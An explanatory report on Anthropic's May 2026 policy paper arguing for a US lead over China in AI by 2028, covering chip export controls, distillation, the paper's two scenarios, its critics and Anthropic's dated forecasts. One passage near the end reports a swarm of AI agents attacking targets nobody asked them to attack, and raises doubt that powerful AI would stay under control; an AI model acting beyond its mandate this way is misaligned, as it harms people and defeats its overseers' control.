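# Anthropic's May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028: its forecast and its case for a US lead over China

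## What Anthropic published and the argument it makes

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, hereafter the 2028 paper, is a policy paper that the American AI company Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", which it equates with a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and it wants American models to be well ahead of Chinese ones by then. It urges the US government to secure that lead by tightening controls on chips, stopping Chinese firms from copying American models and spreading American AI abroad.

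Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven people founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They believed that increasingly powerful AI needed stronger safety measures, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a public purpose, in its case developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *AI company Anthropic files to list shares, heating up race with OpenAI* (2026) gives a valuation of $965 billion around the end of May and annualized revenue of more than $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $2 trillion. According to the news report *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), its biggest expense is computing power, which the paper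 puts at the center of the contest with China.

The publication consists of a short introductory post and a policy paper. The post summarizes the argument and sketches two imagined versions of 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close behind. The paper gives the full argument, the evidence and the recommendations. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* that the publication appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Much of the case was already familiar in Washington. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had presented an earlier version to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

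### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips every time someone uses it. "Compute" means the chips and processing power used for both training and inference. A country short of compute therefore has trouble both building a model and serving it to many users.

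Some developers keep their model's weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, including by removing the developer's safeguards.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, though it can spread advanced abilities faster. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls the method legitimate and widely used, since AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It calls the practice a "distillation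 attack" when a competitor does it at scale and without permission, through fraudulent accounts that break the terms of service. A single prompt in such a campaign may look harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of near-identical requests from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one valuable skill.

Export controls require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules also cover many foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question. Exporters also need a license to ship listed items to foreign organizations on the bureau's Entity List.

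The current chip controls on China began in October 2022, when the bureau restricted sales of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell just under the limit because they passed data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by also counting a chip's total processing performance and performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop Chinese firms from getting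 chips through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded it that spring. It also required a license for the H20, then approved sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, with the government taking 25%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the government did this through a tariff on 14 January 2026 and a rule the next day that replaced a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, with case-by-case review. Six weeks later Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Congress was meanwhile considering limits on renting advanced chips remotely, and the Institute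 for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described the signals from Washington as mixed.

### The argument in six steps

Anthropic does not number its steps, but the reasoning of the 2028 paper runs as follows.

1. AI will soon shift power between states.
2. Whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for them, so democracies should be first.
3. Compute decides who builds them.
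4. The United States and its allies lead in compute.
5. Chinese labs stay close anyway, because they obtain American chips through loopholes and American capabilities through distillation.
6. If the United States closes both channels, it could secure a lead of 12–24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028.

The compute lead is the most plainly factual of these claims, although the figures behind it are projections. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the Chinese technology group, produces 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic also argues that China is held back because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips and cannot make high-bandwidth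 memory at scale.

Anthropic's explanation for why Chinese labs stay close is also presented as fact, but it contains two claims. The first is that smuggling, offshore computing and unauthorized distillation happen. As evidence, Anthropic cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers, press reports of Chinese firms training models in Southeast Asian data centers, and remarks by people in China's own industry. The second claim, that the labs would fall well behind without these channels, is much harder to show. In the introductory post, Anthropic also credits the talent of Chinese researchers, which American rules on chips or accounts don't take away, but it argues that talent will not suffice without enough compute.

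That answer depends on the claim that compute decides who builds the best systems. Anthropic bases the claim on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. This pattern has held over the past decade, and applying it to 2028 is a forecast that it will continue. Some observers object that scarcity pushes Chinese labs to find more efficient methods, which would shrink the American advantage. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute rather than replace it, and that discovering them takes many experiments that also require compute. It expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research on their successors. The disagreement is over whether a lab with far fewer chips can find, or learn from others, enough efficiency to make up the difference. Anthropic judges that "so far" Chinese labs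 have not.

Two of the steps are forecasts. Anthropic's main evidence for the coming shift in power is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. The company also predicts that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. These forecasts extrapolate from one striking case in cybersecurity, an unusually favorable field because software can act on software without waiting for factories or soldiers.

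Anthropic estimates the current US lead at "at least several months" and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. It forecasts that a lead of 12–24 months "may be possible" if loopholes are closed, but gives no calculation linking their closure to that range.

The claim about rules mixes a prediction with a value judgment. Anthropic predicts that the political system in which the leading AI is built will shape the norms everyone else lives with, but it mostly asserts this without arguing for it. It also holds that elected governments should have that influence rather than the CCP. It defends this judgment by pointing to what the party already does with AI, including censorship and the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. It also argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove the need. A reader can share the value judgment and still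 doubt that being first by a year or two gives a country control over the rules.

Anthropic also wants a wide lead because it would allow more time for safety, a reason somewhat separate from the six steps. When competitors are close, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

### Four fronts, and the word "race"

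Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries integrate AI best into their businesses and public services.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the chips, data centers and models on which the world economy runs.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

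Anthropic ranks intelligence first among the fronts, since better models also attract users at home and abroad. But it allows that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by putting them to work faster and selling them more cheaply. Beijing's "AI+" program aims to put AI to work in this way, including in robotics. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra listed only three dimensions, roughly the first three fronts, and was franker about China's strength in putting AI to use. He told senators that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and that its manufacturing and defense industrial base was more than twice the size of America's. The 2028 paper mentions China's cheap and abundant energy only in passing. Anthropic adds resilience in the paper but says only that it will be important.

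Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it "can give the false impression that there is a finish line", and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. Yet it also writes that the race for AI leadership is in large part "a race for compute", and warns of a neck-and-neck race. The inconsistency goes beyond wording. In an open-ended contest, the United States would have to keep renewing a lead of 12–24 months in 2028. But Anthropic also writes of "locking in" the lead and of a once-in-a-generation opportunity, which suggests that whoever is ahead at the right moment stays ahead. Anthropic's belief that advantages compound connects the two views. It holds that more compute yields better algorithms and that better models help build their successors. If that compounding is weak, acting in 2026 is less urgent.

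### What Anthropic asks the US government to do

The first recommendation is to close the loopholes in chip controls. Anthropic wants tighter rules and bigger enforcement budgets against smuggling, and it wants to end Chinese firms' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers. Ending that use would require new rules, because current export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The recommendation also covers chipmaking equipment, where Anthropic is concerned about older deep ultraviolet machines and their maintenance. Chhabra had called equipment the most durable source of American leverage, because a country can smuggle or stockpile chips but needs a full set of machines to keep producing them. One gap, according to the Congressional Research Service, was that in September 2025 Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory,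 was still not on the Entity List and could buy American equipment. Anthropic also expects that fewer chips would mean less distillation, because distilling a model takes at least a certain amount of compute.

The 2028 paper lists looser export controls among the causes of its bad scenario, but its recommendation covers only smuggling, foreign data centers and equipment, not licensed sales. Chhabra had urged the administration in December 2025 to refuse exports of H200-class chips, but it allowed them within weeks.

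Second, Anthropic asks Congress and the executive branch to restrict Chinese access to American models and to deter distillation attacks. It proposes that a law state clearly that such attacks are illegal, that the government punish the labs responsible, and that American AI companies be able to share technical warning signs with one another and the authorities. In September 2025, Anthropic had already barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies headquartered in China or another restricted region. Chhabra asked the government to consider similar limits for the whole sector.

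The remaining recommendation is to promote exports of American AI hardware and models together, so that other countries build on American infrastructure before cheaper Chinese systems become established. This is in some tension with the demand to close loopholes, because a Chinese firm might rent computing time in any new data center abroad that uses American chips. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the export drive is therefore safe only if the rules on remote access come with it. Early in the paper, Anthropic also lists faster adoption of AI within democracies among the things policymakers must do, but the final recommendations contain no measures for domestic adoption or resilience.

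Anthropic also says it supports dialogue on AI safety with experts in China "when possible", because it believes some risks from frontier AI require the two countries to engage. It thinks such talks go best when the United States has a large lead in capabilities, because the lead gives the US influence over safety practice elsewhere. This forecast is contestable, since a government that believes its rival is trying to hold it back may have less reason to cooperate. Dialogue is not among the paper's three recommendations, and Anthropic proposes no forum or agenda for it.

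### The evidence that bears on each step

Researchers can use estimates of chip production, imports and smuggling to test the claim that the United States leads in compute. They can test whether compute decides who builds the best models by comparing model performance over time to see if Chinese labs fall further behind as the difference in chips grows. Court cases, company disclosures and investigative reporting provide evidence about the loopholes and distillation, but they can more easily establish that a channel exists than how much it helps Chinese labs.

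The relevant evidence on the shift in power between states is the record of Anthropic's earlier dated predictions and the history of how quickly past technologies turned into military and economic strength. History also bears on whether the first builder of a technology gets to write its rules. Safety tests of Chinese and American models, and mathematical models of competition between developers, help assess the worry that a close contest makes everyone careless. No measurement settles whether democracies should lead, though evidence about how governments use AI can inform that judgment. The forecast of a 12–24 month lead is the hardest to check in advance. Measurements of the present gap provide a starting point, and the closest thing to a test is how that gap changes after Washington tightens or loosens its policy.

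## The two imagined worlds of 2028

To show what its recommendations could achieve, Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, which this report calls the wide-lead world, the US government has tightened its controls and American models are far ahead. In the second, the neck-and-neck world, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened its rules, and Chinese models are close behind. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by then in either case, so the scenarios differ in who has it and what they do with it.

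| | Wide-lead world | Neck-and-neck world |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lead** | US models are 12–24 months ahead and pulling away. China gets equivalents of 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. | Chinese models are a few months behind. |
| **Compute** | The US advantage widens as allied factories expand and smuggling and offshore access get harder. | China still makes few advanced chips, but its labs use American ones that they buy under license, smuggle or rent abroad. |
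| **Adoption** | Powerful AI is at work in cybersecurity, finance, healthcare and the life sciences. | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and military. |
| **Cyber power** | Defenders in democracies use AI to repair weak points and keep Chinese hackers out. | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure in the US and most other countries. |
| **World market** | The world economy runs on American AI. Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies. | Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries, and run cheap models that are good enough. |
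| **Who sets the rules** | Democracies do, with a growing coalition. | The scenario gives Beijing influence over its foreign markets. Only the introductory post has authoritarian regimes shaping the rules. |

Anthropic estimates that the US lead in 2026 is about the same, a few months, so the gap in model quality in the neck-and-neck world is roughly what it was two years earlier. That world is worse than the present mainly because of what China does with its models. Anthropic says it could come about either because policymakers fail to build on the existing lead or because they loosen the restrictions on chips. Since the scenario includes loosened controls, it doesn't show what would happen if Washington changed nothing.

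The introductory post is more alarming than the scenario itself. It describes Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", whereas in the scenario they never get ahead. Some readers came away with the stronger version. A Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα σε τροχιά να ξεπεράσει τις ΗΠΑ στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, presented the conditional story as a forecast, with a headline in which Anthropic warned that China was on course to overtake the United States by 2028. A Chinese newspaper article, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), put the two countries on "roughly equal footing".

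Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview concerned the CCP being the first to use such a model, which wouldn't happen if China stayed a few months behind. American defenders would have those months to find and fix weaknesses, so Anthropic's claim that democracies in this world "enjoy no security advantages" must depend on China putting its models to use faster.

### The chain of events behind each world

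The wide-lead world depends on five links:

1. Washington closes the loopholes and pays for enforcement, so Chinese labs get fewer American chips and copy less from American models.
2. Chinese chipmakers cannot make up the shortfall without advanced equipment and servicing, so the compute gap widens.
3. With less compute, Chinese labs fall 12–24 months behind.
4. Democracies use the interval to strengthen their cyber defenses and set rules before China has comparable models.
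5. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who extend it further, and it gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

Anthropic offers no calculation for the 12–24 months, and the last step in the scenario is even more speculative because it depends on how Beijing reacts. Anthropic calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that such a lead could instead convince China that it has limited time to act. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Either reaction is possible, but the scenario includes only deterrence, which supports Anthropic's case.

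The neck-and-neck world also depends on five:

1. Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls.
2. Chinese labs train on American chips, distill American models and use those same models as research tools, and so stay within a few months of the frontier.
3. Beijing's AI+ program gets these models into businesses, government and the army, which shifts the balance of power toward China.
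4. American chips meet part of China's domestic demand, so Chinese firms can send older chips abroad and build cheap data centers with them.
5. Countries that come to rely on those data centers fall under Beijing's influence.

The fourth link implies that selling chips to China could help it compete in third countries. But the effect may be small. By the estimate Anthropic cites, Huawei produces so little compared with Nvidia that it would have few chips left to export unless American chips met much of China's domestic demand.

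The third link has a different problem, because Chinese adoption doesn't depend on the loopholes. Beijing would presumably push AI+ just as hard if its models were 18 months behind, and Anthropic concedes that fast adoption can make up for weaker models. Yet Chinese adoption is absent from the wide-lead world. The two stories therefore vary more than one factor, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between them comes from export controls.

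### The unipolar and bipolar worlds of 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn a similar contrast in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He was responding to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had come close to American ones at lower cost. He argued that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China could get them too, both sides would have powerful AI and the world would be "bipolar". Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such models, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips from China. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

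The 2028 paper keeps this structure but changes the conditions. In 2025 the question was whether China would get millions of chips, and the bad outcome was parity. Amodei wrote that even parity might not last, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and had a larger industrial base. In the 2026 paper, even a gap of a few months between the US and China counts as the bad outcome. In the good outcome, China gets powerful AI a year or two late, whereas in the 2025 version it went without.

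In the 2025 essay, the outcome depended on chips alone, and Amodei took no position on distillation. The 2028 paper also makes distillation one of two channels that keep Chinese labs close, so China could fail to get its millions of chips and still end up near the frontier. The paper is more confident, too, that a lead would last. Amodei had written that it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last and that there was "at least the possibility" of a temporary lead becoming durable, whereas in the paper's wide-lead world the lead reinforces itself.

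The scenarios leave out a purpose for the lead that Amodei described in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe and still be in front, though he added that the plan might be futile. The wide-lead world has "breathing room" for setting rules, but nobody in it slows down to make AI systems safe.

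### Jeffrey Ding's charge of a false choice

Critics have objected to the pairing since the 2025 essay. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* replied that an American "AI dystopia" might be preferable to a Chinese one, but that these weren't the only choices. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, made a fuller case against the 2028 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He reads the paper as presenting a choice between supporting Anthropic's leadership and letting authoritarian AI prevail, and he compares this to the false dichotomies of religious fanatics.

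There are two arguments underneath the insult. Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran and see no more reason to expect a Chinese-style internet to make other governments repressive. He also doubts that the world will divide into all-American and all-Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and once offered a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. (He separately disputes that China would adopt AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.)

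The best reply is that Anthropic's paper labels both scenarios "hypothetical" and presents them as illustrations of how today's policy could shape 2028. A member of Congress voting on an enforcement budget does face something close to a two-way choice, and two contrasting stories are a reasonable way to explain the stakes. Ding offers no scenarios of his own, although he writes in a footnote that sketching several more likely ones would be useful. A reader of ChinAI also complained that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance that AI will improve very rapidly. If AI soon does much of the work of building its successors, small differences between countries could grow quickly, and the middle ground Ding has in mind might not last.

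This reply answers the charge that Anthropic believes only two futures are possible, but it is a weaker defense of how the paper uses those futures. Anthropic also writes, without hedging, that the neck-and-neck world "happens if policymakers don't build on our existing lead", and it introduces its recommendations as the way "to ensure we land in scenario one". Calling the stories hypothetical doesn't support these claims about cause and effect.

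A scenario can show that an outcome is possible by describing a path to it with no absurd steps, but it can't show how probable that path is. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a story has five links and each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole story has a 33% chance. A policy decision depends most on how much the policy changes the odds. The case for tighter controls would be strong if they raised the chance of a wide American lead from 10% to 60%, but weak if they raised it from 35% to 40%. Anthropic gives no such figures, and its two stories are compatible with either pair.

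Other scenario writers state their purpose more explicitly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* its "best guess" in a summary that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them. Anthropic used a wider range a few months after the 2028 paper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, describes three scenarios. In the mildest, AI has about as much effect on the American economy as the internet had. A lead of a year or two would matter much less in that world, and the 2028 paper includes no scenario like it.

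### Futures the paper leaves out

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman described eight possible worlds in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, in an essay available as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The eight worlds come from two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Both of Anthropic's scenarios have very powerful AI and a China that wants to lead, so they differ mainly on how easy it is to catch up. Anthropic treats that as something Washington can decide. Sullivan and Feldman think American policy can shift it "at least on the margins", and they want strategies that work in several of the worlds. Observatorio Global's summary of the essay describes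 the method as picking a base case and then testing policies against more dangerous ones.

Anthropic imagines one world with tight controls and a wide US lead, and another with loose controls and a narrow lead. Tight controls with a narrow lead, or loose controls with a wide one, would count against its argument.

Chinese labs might stay close even under tight controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. On past trends this should put them about 13 months ahead, but the institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. Ending distillation completely would therefore produce a lead just inside Anthropic's range. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same 3.25 months, reaching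 the top of the range, 24 months, would take a ratio of nearly 170. Anthropic could answer that compute will count for more as AI takes over research. But ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would still benefit from coming second, even with chip controls and a ban on distillation. They can buy training data for much less a few months after American labs paid full price, and they can read about techniques that others have already proved. Sullivan and Feldman add that chip controls would become essentially useless if China developed good chips of its own.

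The US might also keep a wide lead under loose controls. A license to sell chips does not guarantee sales, as the first weeks of H200 licensing showed, and Anthropic writes that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. In October 2026, months after that licensing began, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) still put the American compute advantage at about nine to one. American companies can also act against distillation without waiting for Congress. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reports early evidence that measures such as hiding its models' full reasoning have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. So far, the US has led by only months despite its large compute advantage, so this future depends on those defenses continuing to work. It is less well supported than the future in which China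 stays close despite tight controls.

The remaining omissions concern what happens after the United States has its lead. In the wide-lead world, the AI systems do what Americans want. Amodei (2026) was less sure of that by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and acknowledged milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies were already ahead when all this happened. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

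Anthropic argues that a wide lead eases the pressure to rush. That applies here too, but several American labs share the frontier in the wide-lead world and would still compete with one another. Amodei answered in the 2025 interview that one law can bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China. That is a fair point, but the scenario includes no such law, and it doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough to use for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first when it would be large enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

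Americans could also misuse the lead at home. Anthropic fears that AI will replace the human enforcers on whom repression depends, but that fear applies to any government that has the technology. In the wide-lead world, a few American companies also have abilities that no foreign rival will match for a year or more. Anthropic writes that democratic values shape these systems, but describes no law or institution that would restrain an elected government or the companies themselves. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek researcher especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Anthropic can still defend its preference for democracies, because courts, elections and a free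 press give Americans means of resistance that Chinese citizens lack. But a larger lead makes it more important that those institutions work.

Finally, the two governments might agree to slow AI development, but neither scenario includes such an agreement. *Science and Technology Daily* accused Anthropic of urging tougher measures instead of dialogue, which is partly unfair because the paper supports talks on safety. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already made a detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while leaving current applications available. Two months after the 2028 paper, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which its creators call "a recommendation, not a prediction".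 In it, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown".

Amodei raised the main objection in 2025, when he doubted that two rival superpowers would give up such a valuable technology without far stronger evidence of danger. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. Sullivan and Feldman also expect a restraint agreement to be fragile, because each side would gain by breaking it and could not easily verify that the other was complying. Amodei has since made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan for slowing AI down. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, whereas Anthropic expects a large lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate.

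How much an agreement with China matters depends on how long safety work takes. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, even the 24-month lead in Anthropic's better world would be too short, and the United States would probably still need an agreement.

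## Anthropic's dated predictions and what is meant to arrive by 2028

Both of Anthropic's 2028 scenarios are set in a world that already has transformative AI. Anthropic predicts this date in only one clause, in the introductory post, where it describes 2028 as the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". It attaches no probability to the prediction. In the policy paper below the post, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the "country of geniuses in a data center" "may be close at hand" and that AI will "quickly approach" that level, but it gives no year. The wide-lead scenario includes AI at that level in 2028, but Anthropic labels the scenario hypothetical.

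The phrase "to have arrived" commits Anthropic to a latest date, so the prediction fails if 2028 ends without the systems. "As early as 2028" would be a much weaker claim, because it gives only the earliest date. Someone who thinks transformative AI will most likely come in 2045, but sees a 5% chance of it in 2028, can honestly say that it could come as early as 2028. They could not say that they expect it by 2028, because "expect" implies that it is more likely than not. "By 2028" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. The end of the year is the fairer deadline, because the wide-lead scenario has American labs still releasing major new models during 2028.

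The wide-lead scenario also requires industries to have adopted powerful AI by 2028, since it describes the country of geniuses as already "a reality across critical industries" that year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei noted that many social consequences of powerful AI might take a few years longer than the technology itself. For the scenario to hold, either the systems would have to arrive well before 2028, or businesses would have to adopt them faster than Amodei's note suggests. Otherwise, the scenario would be wrong even if the systems arrived when forecast.

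### How "transformative AI" became "AGI"

The press reported the prediction as "AGI by 2028". The 2028 paper never uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Amodei has long avoided it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he called it an imprecise term with too much "sci-fi baggage and hype" and proposed "powerful AI" instead. Others still use "AGI" when describing his or Anthropic's views. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* treats the two terms as synonyms, saying that he uses "powerful AI" in place of the more common "AGI". In ChinAI, Ding describes Anthropic, in his own words, as telling policymakers that "we need democratic AGI to save the world".

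Substituting "AGI" changes the claim, because AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Amodei's standard is AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at once. A system could therefore count as AGI and still fall well short of what Anthropic predicts.

Reports of these predictions also tend to omit their hedges. The January edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two. In the essay Axios was describing, Amodei specifically declined to say that powerful AI was definitely coming that soon, and instead saw "a decent chance" of it in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few.

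### What Amodei means by powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines powerful AI by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything available to a person working remotely, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
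3. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do.

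Anthropic has used versions of this definition ever since, some more demanding than others. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) described a more capable AI, which completes tasks that would take people "months or years", such as curing diseases. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In his essay on DeepSeek later that month, Amodei wrote more loosely of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Anthropic (2025) used a less demanding definition in a March submission to the White House, which was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. That version required the AI only to match Nobel Prize winners and left out the millions of copies. The 2028 paper describes the country of geniuses simply as a "level of intelligence".

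Jack Clark, another co-founder, predicts a different event in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026). He estimates when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help, which is the full form of recursive self-improvement. This might lead quickly to powerful AI, but a system could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at biology.

### Two years of dated statements

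The remaining sources are Anthropic's web post summarizing its White House submission, Amodei's June 2026 essay in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how governments should respond to AI, and an NDTV article. The article, *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), quotes Clark's October 2026 revision of his estimate.

| Date | Source | What would arrive | Timing, in the original words | Confidence |
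|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Essay by Amodei | Powerful AI | "as early as 2026" | Possible; "could take much longer" |
| January 2025 | Article by Amodei and Pottinger | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering | "By 2027" | Likely |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek essay by Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "in 2026-2027" | "Most likely" |
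| March 2025 | White House submission by Anthropic | Powerful AI | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Possible |
| March 2025 | Same submission | "Powerful AI technology" | "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029 | Certain ("will be built") |
| March 2025 | Web post by Anthropic | Powerful AI | "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Expected |
| January 2026 | Essay by Amodei | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years away" | "A decent chance"; "could also be considerably further out" |
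| May 2026 | Newsletter by Clark | A model that trains its own successor | "by the end of 2028" | About 60%, with 30% for 2027 |
| May 2026 | The 2028 paper, by Anthropic | Transformative AI | "to have arrived" in 2028 | Expected |
| June 2026 | Essay by Amodei | Powerful AI | "a year or two longer" | Likely, if the scaling laws hold |
| October 2026 | Clark, quoted by NDTV | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | "in 2027" | More likely than in 2028 |

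Read literally, the 2028 paper contradicts none of the earlier statements. Ding asks why Anthropic "went from 2026 to 2028", but 2026 is the start of the DeepSeek essay's window and 2028 is the latest date in the new paper's. The essay's window ran through 2027, so AI that arrived in December 2027 would fit both.

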